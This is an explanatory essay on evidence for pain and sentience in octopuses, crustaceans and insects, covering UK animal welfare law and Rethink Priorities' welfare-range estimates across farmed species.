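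*Designing Brains for Pain* raises a more specific doubt about octopuses. An octopus with one brain region removed still swims away from harm and still learns from shocks to avoid things it sees. That learning depends on other regions. The paper argues that if pain drives all these reactions, several separate regions would each have to generate it, which is unlikely given their wiring. But the removals show only which regions each reaction needs. Pain might arise in a region that the surgery left intact and influence the others, or some of the reactions might not involve pain. The argument does show how little anyone knows about where in an octopus's brain pain would occur.

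### Recognition without much protection

The British government had already extended its rules on animal experiments to the common octopus in 1993, although its advisers said the evidence was too weak to be certain that cephalopods could suffer. It added all other cephalopods in 2012.

On 19 November 2021, the day LSE announced the findings, ministers accepted the recommendation and extended their bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, said the science was "now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain", as quoted in a notice of the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. His claim was firmer than the review, which had said that nobody could put the question beyond reasonable doubt. It was also broader,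 since most molluscs are snails, mussels and other animals that the team had not assessed.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all vertebrates other than humans, along with cephalopods and decapods, as sentient. It also set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which helps Parliament check whether ministers consider animal welfare when they make policy. But the Act doesn't regulate what a fishmonger, a cook or a scientist may do to a lobster. For that, other laws matter, and they define "animal" in different ways. The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026), a letter dated 8 January 2026, compared them:

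| Law in England | Purpose | Cephalopods | Decapods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Makes ministers answer for how policy affects welfare | Covered | Covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Bans cruelty and requires proper care of animals that people keep | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Requires licences for harmful experiments | Covered | Not covered |
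| Rules on welfare at the time of killing (2015) | Forbid avoidable pain, distress or suffering | Covered | Covered |
| Rules on farmed animals (2007) | Set standards for keeping them | Not covered | Not covered |

A researcher can therefore carry out a painful experiment on a crab without the licence, ethical review or training that the law would require for the same experiment on an octopus. The committee called such differences scientifically unjustifiable and recommended using the 2022 definition in the other laws. Ministers can already extend the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to invertebrates by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament, if they are satisfied, on scientific evidence, that the animals can experience pain or suffering. Birch and colleagues had advised in 2021 that the evidence met this condition.

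Recognising these animals as sentient does little by itself to change practices such as live boiling. In 2021 the team recommended banning live boiling and cutting up live animals wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animals are first effectively stunned with electricity. Stunning reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water but doesn't eliminate it, so the team called it better than nothing. For animals that aren't stunned, the team considered it most reasonable to spike a crab in two places, split a lobster along its whole body, or kill either with a purpose-built electrical device.

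The government has not adopted this ban. In its Animal Welfare Strategy for England, published in December 2025, it called live boiling an unacceptable way to kill crustaceans and promised guidance on which methods comply with existing law. The rules on killing already forbade avoidable suffering, but according to the January letter, no guidance explained what this meant for decapods or cephalopods. Guidance could settle that question and would be quicker to introduce than a ban, though a clear ban would be easier to enforce. The Animal Sentience Committee sent an opinion on the strategy to a committee of MPs in March 2026. It welcomed the strategy overall but found that the wider protection of these animals still needed attention.

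The government has also moved cautiously on experiments. In a letter dated 6 March, *Regulation of decapods used in science* (2026), the Home Office announced a phased approach that includes endorsing industry-led welfare standards. These standards could improve how laboratories treat crabs and crayfish, but they are not the same as the licences the 1986 Act requires for work on octopuses.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to two Defra ministers. Veit (2026) reproduces it in *Breaking News*. The signatories, including Andrew Crump, who wrote the 2021 review with four others, support the committee's call for consistent definitions. They note that neither the Animal Welfare Act nor the law on experiments covers crabs and lobsters.

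They also ask for a clear procedure for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of another group of animals. Ministers can add animals to the 2022 Act, but no rule determines when they should consider doing so. The review of decapods and cephalopods happened because Defra chose to commission it. The signatories think the lack of a procedure matters most for insects, which companies already farm for food and animal feed.

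## Bees and crickets: evidence of pain in small brains

Honeybees have fewer than a million neurons, yet they can learn the abstract relations "same" and "different". Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained bees to look at a coloured disc at the entrance to a maze and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns without further training, and bees that had learned the rule with smells could apply it to colours.

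Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue that such abilities may need very few neurons. Models of neural networks suggest that small numbers of neurons can support counting, attention and simple kinds of categorisation. They attribute the large brains of large animals partly to the bigger neurons that large bodies require and partly to many copies of the same circuits. These copies make the senses more precise, add detail to perception and increase storage. They doubt that the copies produce new kinds of behaviour, and think that a brain's division into modules and the connections between them may matter more.

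Vera Vasas and Chittka (2019) later simulated a network of four neurons that could estimate how many items were in a display. Four neurons were enough because bees inspect items one at a time as they fly. The network only has to register each change in brightness as the bee passes and keep a running total.

If four neurons can count, neuron number is a poor guide to what an insect can do, and counting is a poor sign that an insect feels anything. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, discusses learned helplessness, an example closer to suffering. Dogs that have received inescapable shocks later struggle to learn how to avoid shocks, even when avoiding them is easy. Psychologists have used this as a model of depression, partly because mammals in this state also lose interest in other things. Fruit flies show something similar, though in flies the effect doesn't seem to spread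 to other behaviour. A cockroach's leg connected only to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons, with no brain, also shows something similar. Adamo concludes that either 1,000 neurons can be depressed or learned helplessness can occur without any feeling, and the second seems far more likely.

A small brain is no reason to rule out sentience in insects either. The tarantula hawk, a large wasp, has about 1.8 million neurons, as many as the Algerian sand gecko, Rowe notes in *Research Summary*, a digest of a paper by the insect biologist Meghan Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer. Anyone who ruled out sentience in the wasp because it has too few neurons would have to rule it out in the gecko too.

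### Heat against sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would tolerate harmful heat to get better food. They let 41 bumblebees forage individually among four feeders. Two feeders, marked with one colour, always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with a second colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Each bee first foraged with all four feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, it foraged again with the first two feeders heated to 55 °C.

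When all the feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them cut their share of the bees' feeding from 50% to 30%. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees fed more often from the hot ones. The bees were therefore weighing the heat against the sugar.

The statistical evidence is not very strong. The key result is that the sugar content of the alternatives mattered more when the good feeders were hot, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3.9% of the time. Every bee also experienced the heated feeders second, so practice might have made the bees choosier about sugar, but it can't explain why they avoided the hot feeders when the sugar was equal.

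This experiment improves on the hermit crab experiment because the bees relied on memory. A bee can't tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it. Between the first foraging trip and the last, the average number of times a bee landed on a feeder and left without feeding fell from 2.45 to 1.09, so the bees had apparently learned which colours or places to choose. Crump and colleagues add that the bees made similar choices in tests without sugar or heat. Hunger could not have produced that result by dulling the bees' heat receptors.

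A sceptic can still explain the choices without assuming that bees feel anything. Sugar might raise the value a bee attaches to a colour and heat might lower it, so that the bee goes to the colour with the higher total. Crump's team would accept much of this description, since it has bees weighing good and bad in a common currency. The team argues that in people, pleasure and pain plausibly serve as that currency. The experiment can show that bees have such a currency, but not that they feel pleasure or pain.

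The brain also adjusts how fruit flies react to heat. According to the Chittka Lab, hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump, but hunger no longer makes them less likely to do so.

### Tending a burned antenna

For decades, sceptics cited the observation that insects don't tend their wounds, but nobody had measured whether they do. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched 30 bumblebees on one antenna with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C, which does no lasting damage if the contact is brief. They touched another 28 with an unheated iron and left 24 untouched. This is how long the bees groomed each antenna in the first two minutes, on average:

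| Iron | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

Over the full 25 minutes, however, heat made no detectable difference. The bees groomed the touched antenna for about 18 seconds and the other for about 2, whether or not the iron had been hot. After correction for the number of periods tested, the effect of heat was statistically significant only in the first two minutes. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the nerve signals from the burn faded after that. Mice injected with an irritant also groom for about three minutes and then stop, though they start again later as inflammation sets in.

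Manzi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, ran a better-controlled version on crickets, which farms raise in huge numbers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, the team used 80 crickets, half of them female. Each cricket went through three treatments in random order: five seconds of contact with an iron at 65 °C, contact with an unheated iron, and handling without contact. Observers who didn't know which treatment a cricket had received then scored ten minutes of video.

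Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom an antenna touched with a hot iron as one touched with an unheated iron, and they spent about four times as long grooming after the hot iron as after handling alone. Each cricket was compared with itself, so differences between individuals couldn't produce the result. The blind scoring also guards against observers seeing what they expect.

The team also tested the crickets in more and less stressful surroundings and found no effect on grooming. Manzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is consistent, but the criterion is *flexible* self-protection, and grooming that stays the same in different surroundings is not obviously flexible. Although the experiment shows that crickets direct their grooming to the right place, it doesn't show that they adjust it to their circumstances.

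Even well-aimed grooming can occur without feeling. Gibbons and colleagues point out that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain, and argue that animals with severed spines aim their movements only roughly. Frogs are a counterexample. Olga Fukson and colleagues (1980) disconnected frogs' spinal cords from their brains, then put an irritant on a forelimb. The frogs wiped it off with a hind leg, and adjusted their aim when the experimenters moved the forelimb.

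Ordinary cleaning is another possible explanation. *Colony defence in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* reports that more bumblebees groomed, and for longer, a few minutes after their nest was disturbed, and suggests that they may have been recovering from stress or removing dirt. General stress wouldn't make an insect favour one antenna, but a heated antenna might work badly, and insects groom their antennae to keep them working. Researchers could test this by checking whether a painkiller reduces the grooming without making the animal sluggish.

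### Ants four days after an injury

A reaction that lasts for days is harder to dismiss as a reflex. In people, an injury can make harmless things painful, such as a shirt rubbing against sunburn. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) looked for a similar change in black garden ants. They anaesthetised the ants, then cut off one foot in 100 of them, burned one foot in another 100, and only handled 100 more. They later filmed the ants on a plate that warmed in steps to 42 °C. Uninjured ants liked a surface at 32 °C but avoided one at 38 °C.

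Four days after the injury, the ants with amputations sped up once the plate reached 36 °C, compared with 38 °C for the uninjured ants. The results for burned ants were contradictory. They didn't speed up until 40 °C, but they began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants. The burns may have made walking difficult, since 30 of the burned ants had died by then, compared with 13 of the uninjured ones. Neither injury made the ants' reactions increase more steeply at temperatures that were already harmful, although the amputations had on some measures during the first day.

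The thresholds come from comparing each group with its own behaviour at milder temperatures. A rise that is statistically significant in one group but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups. But fruit flies show a similar pattern. Uninjured flies try to escape at about 42 °C and flies that have lost a leg at 38 °C, according to the magazine Asterisk. The injury kills inhibitory neurons in the fly's nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. This explains how an injury could make an insect more sensitive for a long time, and it also shows that the change can begin in a part of the nervous system unlikely to produce feeling.

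### Six orders of insects

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies using the eight criteria that informed Britain's decision on crabs and octopuses. They assessed adults and juveniles separately in six orders, the large groups into which biologists divide insects. The table separates criteria that insects fail from those that remain unsettled because the evidence is poor or absent.

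| Insects | Criteria met | Criteria shown to fail | Criteria unresolved | Evidence of pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | 0 | 2 | Strong |
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | 0 | 2 | Strong |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants | 4 | 0 | 4 | Substantial |
| Adult butterflies and moths | 3–4 | 0 | 4–5 | Substantial |
| Adult crickets and grasshoppers | 3–4 | 0 | 4–5 | Substantial |
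| Juvenile cockroaches and flies, and caterpillars in their last stage | 3–4 | 0 | 4–5 | Substantial |
| Adult beetles and the other juveniles | Fewer than 3 | 0 | 6 or more | Less than substantial |

The differences between rows may mostly reflect how much researchers have studied each group. Barrett (2024), in *New frontiers in animal welfare science*, points out that the American cockroach and the fruit fly are standard laboratory animals, so researchers have had more chances to find evidence in them. Cockroaches' higher score doesn't mean they are more likely than bees to feel pain. Most of the evidence for each order comes from only one or two species.

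In a discussion of the summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, Barrett gives the nematode *C. elegans* as an example of an animal that does fail a criterion. By one analysis, its fully mapped nervous system has no region that integrates information from different senses. The review found no comparable evidence of absence for any insect.

One experiment tested whether injured bees seek pain relief. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan offered bees plain sugar solution and sugar solution containing morphine (*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, 2017). Injured bees did not take more of the morphine solution than uninjured bees did. Crump and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because insects lack the opioid receptors on which morphine acts in vertebrates. Both feeders were also available at the same time, so a bee might not have linked the drug's later effects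 to the right feeder. Both objections are sound, so the experiment could hardly have detected a wish for relief, and the criterion remains untested. A review of other arthropods, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023), also found no evidence that any of them prefer painkillers.

The honeybee study noted that nobody had yet reported prolonged grooming of an injury in bees, and proposed trade-off experiments as another approach. Work on bumblebees has since provided evidence of both grooming and trade-offs, though the grooming was brief. Gibbons and colleagues count the grooming as a fifth criterion for bees, wasps and ants, which would raise their grade to "strong". But two minutes of behaviour in one species of bumblebee is weak evidence about ants and wasps.

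### Moods, play and sleep

Other researchers have looked for something like mood. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2011) taught honeybees that one smell meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine, then shook some of the bees as a predator might. The shaken bees were more likely to reject a smell between the two, much as anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous signs as bad. Bumblebees show the opposite bias after an unexpected drop of sugar. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation, that the sugar increases the bumblebees' appetite and so makes them more likely to respond to ambiguous cues.

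Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2022) found that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without any reward, and one bee did so 117 times. Bees also came to prefer the colour of a chamber where they had found balls. An appetite for food can't easily explain this preference. It suggests that bees value the activity, though it doesn't show that they enjoy it.

A review in *Philosophical Transactions B* concludes that the evidence from insects adds up to "an increasing probability" of some form of subjective experience. *Do Insects Experience Consciousness?*, Queen Mary University of London's summary of the review, lists five areas of evidence: states resembling emotion, a sense of self, prediction, attention and sleep. For example, bumblebees allow for their own width when they fly through gaps, and honeybees can decline a task that is too hard for them.

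Only the first of the five areas bears directly on sentience, because an animal could attend, predict and sleep without anything feeling good or bad. Chittka and Niven's argument also applies to several of these findings. If small circuits can produce attention, it isn't clear how far finding attention in an animal should raise the probability that it has experiences.

### An insect version of the midbrain

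Behaviour is not the only basis for thinking that insects have experiences. In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein made an argument from how their brains work:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and nearby structures combine information from the senses, the state of the body and the animal's position into one model of the animal in its surroundings, which guides its next action.
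2. Such a model is enough for a basic kind of experience. Here Barron and Klein rely on Merker, who had argued that the human brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex.
3. Insect brains build a similar model with different structures.
4. Therefore, insects have a basic kind of experience.

There is good evidence for part of the third step. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) recorded from the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, while a fruit fly walked on a ball. A patch of activity moved around a ring of neurons like a compass needle as the fly turned, even in the dark. The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain, store much of what an insect learns. Barron and Klein contrast a starving nematode, which moves around more, with a hungry ant or bee, which travels to a place where it has found food before.

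Adamo disputes the second step. She cites a study of patients with electrodes in their brains who had to move as soon as a laser pulse hurt. Two areas involved in pain, the insula and the amygdala, became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest response, apparently before the patients felt anything. She takes this to show that pain arises only when a wider network, including parts of the cortex, combines the signals with emotion, memory and thought. The timing shows that some early processing is unconscious in people, but it leaves open whether every conscious animal needs the same network.

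Adamo objects to the third step because of how insect brains are wired. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 neurons, but only a few hundred carry signals out. In 2019 researchers also knew of no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the part of the central complex that helps flies escape from harm. The two centres seemed to process harm separately, without the integration she thinks pain requires. She warned that better maps might change this conclusion. Feng Li and colleagues (2020) then traced the connections of a fruit fly's mushroom body and found direct links to the central complex. This weakens the claim that the two centres work in isolation, although nobody knows whether the links help to produce pain.

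Even if every step of Barron and Klein's argument is right, it supports only the claim that insects have experience in the wide sense, which need not be pleasant or unpleasant. To conclude that insects can suffer, we would also need evidence that the insect's model includes good and bad, which is why the experiments with heat and sugar matter.

### Insects that carry on when injured

The best-known argument against insect pain comes from Craig Eisemann and colleagues, who in 1984 described insects behaving normally after severe injuries. Some walked on a crushed leg as firmly as before, and others kept feeding while a predator ate them. Adamo adds that injured cockroaches and Mormon crickets will eat their own exposed guts even when they aren't short of food, behavior that is hard to imagine in a mammal in pain.

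Most of these reports are anecdotes, and Eisemann's team didn't measure how firmly the insects stepped. When researchers severely wounded black soldier fly larvae, only 0.63% tried to eat the injured part, according to Rowe. An insect also has a stiff outer skeleton and six legs, so limping may not protect it as it would a dog. Still, in the ant experiments, 43% of burned ants limped after 20 minutes, compared with 3% of uninjured ones. However, the observers knew which ants were burned, and the damage alone could have caused the limp.

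Those who argue that insects feel pain also say that an insect may suppress its reaction to an injury when something else matters more, as soldiers sometimes do in battle. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022), in *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, explain that an animal injured in a fight can fight better if its brain dampens its response to the wound. IFLScience quotes a paper that applies this idea to male mantises, which keep mating while the female eats their heads, but a mantis without a head can't set priorities with its brain. Kenneth Roeder showed in the 1930s that removing the head sets off the mating movements because it removes nerve cells that normally hold them back.

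If tending a wound counts as evidence of pain and ignoring one counts as suppressed pain, no behaviour can count as evidence against pain. Researchers should attribute a missing response to suppression only if they have found signals from the brain that dampen the response, or have shown that the same insect reacts to the same injury when it has no competing priorities.

### The cost of feeling, and robots

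Adamo's remaining argument is that evolution should favour flies that avoid harm without feeling pain, provided that this is possible. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a small animal can't support many. If feeling pain took just 100 extra neurons, they would enlarge a fruit fly's brain by 0.1%. As a share of the whole brain, one neuron is roughly a million times larger in a fly than in a human.

She argues that it is, citing robots and video game characters. Researchers have simulated a robot that normally accepts poor food but takes only good food when a predator is near. A robotic rat programmed to treat being wet as "discomfort" learned to find its way out of a water maze. Characters in *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds. All of them run on fairly simple programs, yet they do things that researchers have counted as signs of pain in animals.

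Video game characters can limp without feeling pain, which is a good reason not to treat any single behaviour as proof. But programmers copied that limp from injured people, whereas nobody designed crickets to look hurt, and a copied sign is much weaker evidence of pain than one that evolved. Barrett and Fischer argue more generally that when sceptics show a behaviour could occur without pain, they haven't shown that the absence of pain best explains all the evidence together.

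Adamo's argument that insects are unlikely to have evolved feeling because it requires extra neurons also applies to other animals. If a circuit without feeling could do everything that pain does with fewer neurons, mice should have evolved that circuit too, and few people doubt that mice feel pain. Adamo could reply that extra neurons are less of a burden for mice, but mice would still gain nothing from them. Her argument also assumes that feeling requires neurons beyond those that integrate information and guide choices, and nobody knows whether it does. If feeling is instead part of what such circuits do, an insect that needs the circuits would have feeling without any extra neurons.

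Adamo concludes that insect pain is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Barrett and Fischer claim that the question is open and that most of the 1984 arguments no longer hold, but not that insects feel pain. They also point out that people who cite Eisemann's paper often overlook one of its conclusions, that insects should be treated with caution anyway.

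## Estimating how much a pig, a bee or a shrimp can suffer

Accepting that pigs, bees and shrimp can all suffer isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget among them. Between May 2021 and October 2022, Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, led by Fischer, tried to make such comparisons possible by estimating the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a time, and the project expressed each one as a fraction of the human range. If a species has a welfare range of 0.5, its best and worst experiences are about half as intense as a human's. "Best" for humans means the average welfare of an average person in full health, not ecstasy.

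The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. People who reject hedonism can still use the results, because pleasure and pain matter on most other theories of welfare. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more.

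A welfare range describes intensity at one moment, so a range of a third for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives also requires lifespans. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. But most practical decisions concern improving lives for a certain time, and the welfare range is the relevant figure for those.

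### Forty hens and one healthy year

Health economists measure the harm of disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, and many funders compare charities by what it costs to avert one. Fischer (2024), in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, applies the same unit to animals. Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with hens that move from conventional cages to a cage-free system:

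1. Suppose hens have 10% of the human welfare range. If human welfare runs from −50 to +50, theirs runs from −5 to +5.
2. Suppose the average caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, at −2.5, and the average cage-free hen a quarter as badly off, at −1.25.
3. Each hen then gains 1.25 units for every year out of the cage.
4. A year of full human health is worth 50 units, so the gain is 1.25 / 50, or 0.025 DALYs per hen per year.

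The shortcut gives 10% × 25% = 2.5%. (Rethink Priorities prints 2.25% in one line, but its final figure of 0.025 is correct.) On these assumptions, freeing 40 hens for a year does as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life.

All three percentages are illustrative. The number of hens falls from 40 to 12 if we use the project's own estimate for chickens, 0.332, and rises to 1,560 if we use a weight of 1/390, based on the neuron count.

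The conversion also assumes that the best and worst states are equally far from neutral. If hens' welfare ran from −9 to +1, their range would still be 10% of the human one, but the same reform would gain 2.25 units and avert 0.045 DALYs, nearly twice as much. Rethink Priorities gives 0.225 DALYs for a similar case in which human welfare runs from 0 to 100, but 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225.

### From the purpose of feelings to a list of traits

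The team had no direct measure of intensity, so it began with theories of what pleasant and unpleasant feelings are for. They might motivate an animal by marking things as good or bad, let it compare different options, such as food and safety, on a single scale, or help it learn what to repeat and what to avoid. If so, an animal that represents its surroundings in more detail, makes more complex decisions or has a richer emotional life might also have more intense feelings.

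This is the weakest step in the method, because all three functions could become more sophisticated without any feeling becoming stronger, as in Shevlin's compression account.

The team listed more than 90 traits, including reversal learning, parental care and behaviour that resembles anxiety. Specialists searched the literature on each species and rated each trait "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no" or "likely no", or "unknown" when they found nothing relevant. The team found it hard to apply the same standard to every species. At first, honeybees received "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C), while pigs received "lean no". The team then noticed that it had held pigs to a higher standard and changed the pigs' rating.

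Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how computer simulations turned these ratings into numbers:

1. For each trait, the program picks a probability at random from the band for its rating, such as 0.75 to 1 for "likely yes". It then uses that probability to decide whether the animal has the trait in this run. An unknown trait counts as absent.
2. The program adds up the traits, counting those that the team was highly confident about five times.
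3. It divides the total by the human total, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. It repeats the process 10,000 times to produce a spread of results.

Suppose the list had only ten ordinary traits, worth one point each, and two important ones, worth five points each. The human total would be 10 + (2 × 5) = 20. An animal with six ordinary traits and one important one would score 6 + 5 = 11, which gives a welfare range of 11/20, or 0.55.

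A plain total is only one of the ways the team combined the traits. The *Moral Weight Explainer*, an unsigned guide to the project, lists nine models. Three use plain totals, one of all the traits, one of all except the social ones, and one of only those the team was most confident about. Two cube the totals, which widens the gaps between species and would turn the 0.55 in the example into 0.17. Another emphasises pleasure and pain.

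A "higher and lower pleasures" model, inspired by John Stuart Mill, gives extra weight to cognitive abilities. The "undiluted experience" model does the reverse, on the theory that an animal that can't reason about its fear may feel it more fully. The ninth model is the neuron count. The team gave each model a weight of one-ninth. It left out a model in which all species have equal ranges, because critics could accuse the team of biasing the results in favour of animals.

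### Flickering lights and the chance of feeling nothing

The team then allowed for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than others. A flashing light looks steady above a certain rate, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, which is higher in some animals than in humans. In earlier work for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks that rate. Together these give a 28% chance that the welfare range of an animal with twice a human's flicker-fusion frequency should be doubled, which raises its expected welfare range by 28%.

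Flicker fusion may not justify any allowance for time perception. It measures how quickly an animal's visual system responds, and a fast-flying insect needs quick vision whether or not it feels more per second. Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes all scaling between species, including any allowance for time perception, as an optional step in its framework, which Schuck-Paim's team used to estimate the pain of suffocating trout.

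Finally, the team multiplied each welfare range by the probability that the species is sentient. It started from probabilities that three of its researchers had estimated in 2019, then raised them for animals with more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans have, and lowered them for animals with fewer. This partly answers Mason and Lavery's objection that many signs of pain also occur without feeling. But the size of the adjustment depends on an exponent of 1/4, and Duffy concedes that 1/2 or 1/6 would be equally justified.

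These are the results, with humans at 1. The welfare ranges already include the adjustment for sentience.

| Animal | Probability of sentience (median) | Welfare range: 5th percentile | Welfare range: median | Welfare range: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.33 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
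| Bee | 0.42 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.33 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.33 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.31 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Crab | 0.31 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.22 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.04 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

Bees rank above salmon, which Rethink Priorities finds implausible. It kept the result because it knew of no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary, and because the plausible ranges for the two animals overlap so much. One likely cause is that the 2019 estimates of sentience didn't cover salmon or carp, so the team started from the figures for crabs. If salmon had the same probability of sentience as chickens, their median would be nearly three times as high, well above the bee's.

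The low ends of the ranges for pigs and chickens come almost entirely from the neuron count. The neuron-count model produced one in nine of the simulated values, and these were so much lower than the others that they make up most of the bottom 11% of the results, including the 5th percentile. By Duffy's figures, a pig has about 0.5% as many neurons as a human, and its lower bound is 0.005. Without the neuron count, the pig's lower bound would be 0.199, while its median would rise by only about 0.05. Someone who uses 0.005 as a cautious reading of all the evidence is therefore relying mainly on the neuron count.

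The shrimp's upper bound is above 1 because some combinations of assumptions imply that a shrimp can feel more intensely than a human. Both the flicker-fusion adjustment and the undiluted experience model can have this effect. Such high values are too rare to move the median much, but they raise the mean to 0.19. Expected-value calculations use the mean, so a funder who relies on them would give shrimp more than six times as much weight as one who uses the median.

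As Duffy points out, the percentiles cover uncertainty within the method but not the chance that the method is wrong. Rethink Priorities' own views are less precise than the figures in the table. Assuming hedonism, and that the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of ten of the human range. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of those four vertebrates. It calls the figures placeholders, but since 2023 Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, has combined them with its staff's own estimates to compare the scale of different problems.

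### The book's three models

The estimates in Fischer (2024), in *Weighing animal welfare*, an academic book based on the same project, come from a different set of models. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, describes three, and the forum thread *discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* quotes the weight the book gives to each:

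- **Simple additive model (60%).** This counts how many of 48 traits a species has.
- **Neurophysiological model (30%).** This combines the number of neurons, the number in regions that associate information from the senses, and how densely they are packed.
- **Equality model (10%).** This gives every species the same welfare range as humans.

Neuron counts therefore have more influence in the book than online, despite Shriver's arguments against them. But the book also includes the equality model, which the team had left out of the online estimates, and this raises the results. In a weighted average, the equality model alone gives every sentient animal at least 0.1. The book puts the probability that shrimp are sentient at 40%, so they would get at least 0.04 from this model alone, which is more than their online median.

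The book's mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs (down from 0.48 online), 0.40 for chickens (up from 0.33) and 0.24 for carp (up from 0.18). These changes are small compared with the uncertainty, but anyone who quotes a figure should say which version it comes from and whether it is a mean or a median. On the book's web page, Fischer calls the results "tentative, proof-of-concept".

One participant in the forum thread complains that the book seems to spend only one line on the weights, and calls them close to arbitrary. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% chose the 2nd and the rest split evenly, the average answer would be 45.2, when the correct answer is 2. The comparison is a little unfair, since physicists can measure gravity but nobody can measure a welfare range. Dropping a model also means giving it a weight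 of zero. But he is right that a model with a small, guessed weight can determine the result when it gives a much larger number than the others.

### One exponent that reproduces the book

In June 2026 Vasco Grilo pointed out, in a comment on Brobin's post, that a simple formula fits the book's estimates well:

welfare range = (the animal's neurons / a human's neurons)^0.188

He found the exponent by plotting the logarithms of both quantities and drawing the best straight line that gives humans a value of 1. By his calculation, this line accounts for 79% of the variation. An exponent of 1 would make welfare ranges directly proportional to neuron counts, and an exponent of 0 would make them all equal. This is what three different exponents imply:

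| Animal | Neurons, as a fraction of a human's | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1/390 | 0.0026 | 0.051 | 0.33 |
| Honeybee | about 1/90,000 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Shrimp | about 1/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

With an exponent of 0.188, an animal with one-fortieth as many neurons as another has half its welfare range. The book's estimates are therefore closer to treating species as equals (an exponent of 0) than to a plain neuron count (an exponent of 1). The fit also lets people who disagree argue about a single number, the exponent. Grilo considers any exponent from 0 to 2 a reasonable best guess. At 0, a shrimp's welfare range is the same as a human's, and at 2 it is a trillionth of a human's.

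The fit doesn't show that neurons determine how much an animal can suffer. Neuron counts were among the book's inputs, so its results were bound to show some relationship with them. Brobin suggests that the fit also arises because the additive model counts mental abilities, and animals may need more neurons to have more of them. Animals with few neurons also tend to have lower estimated probabilities of sentience, which lowers their figures further. Any other quantity that rises roughly as a power of neuron number would fit about as well, with a different exponent.

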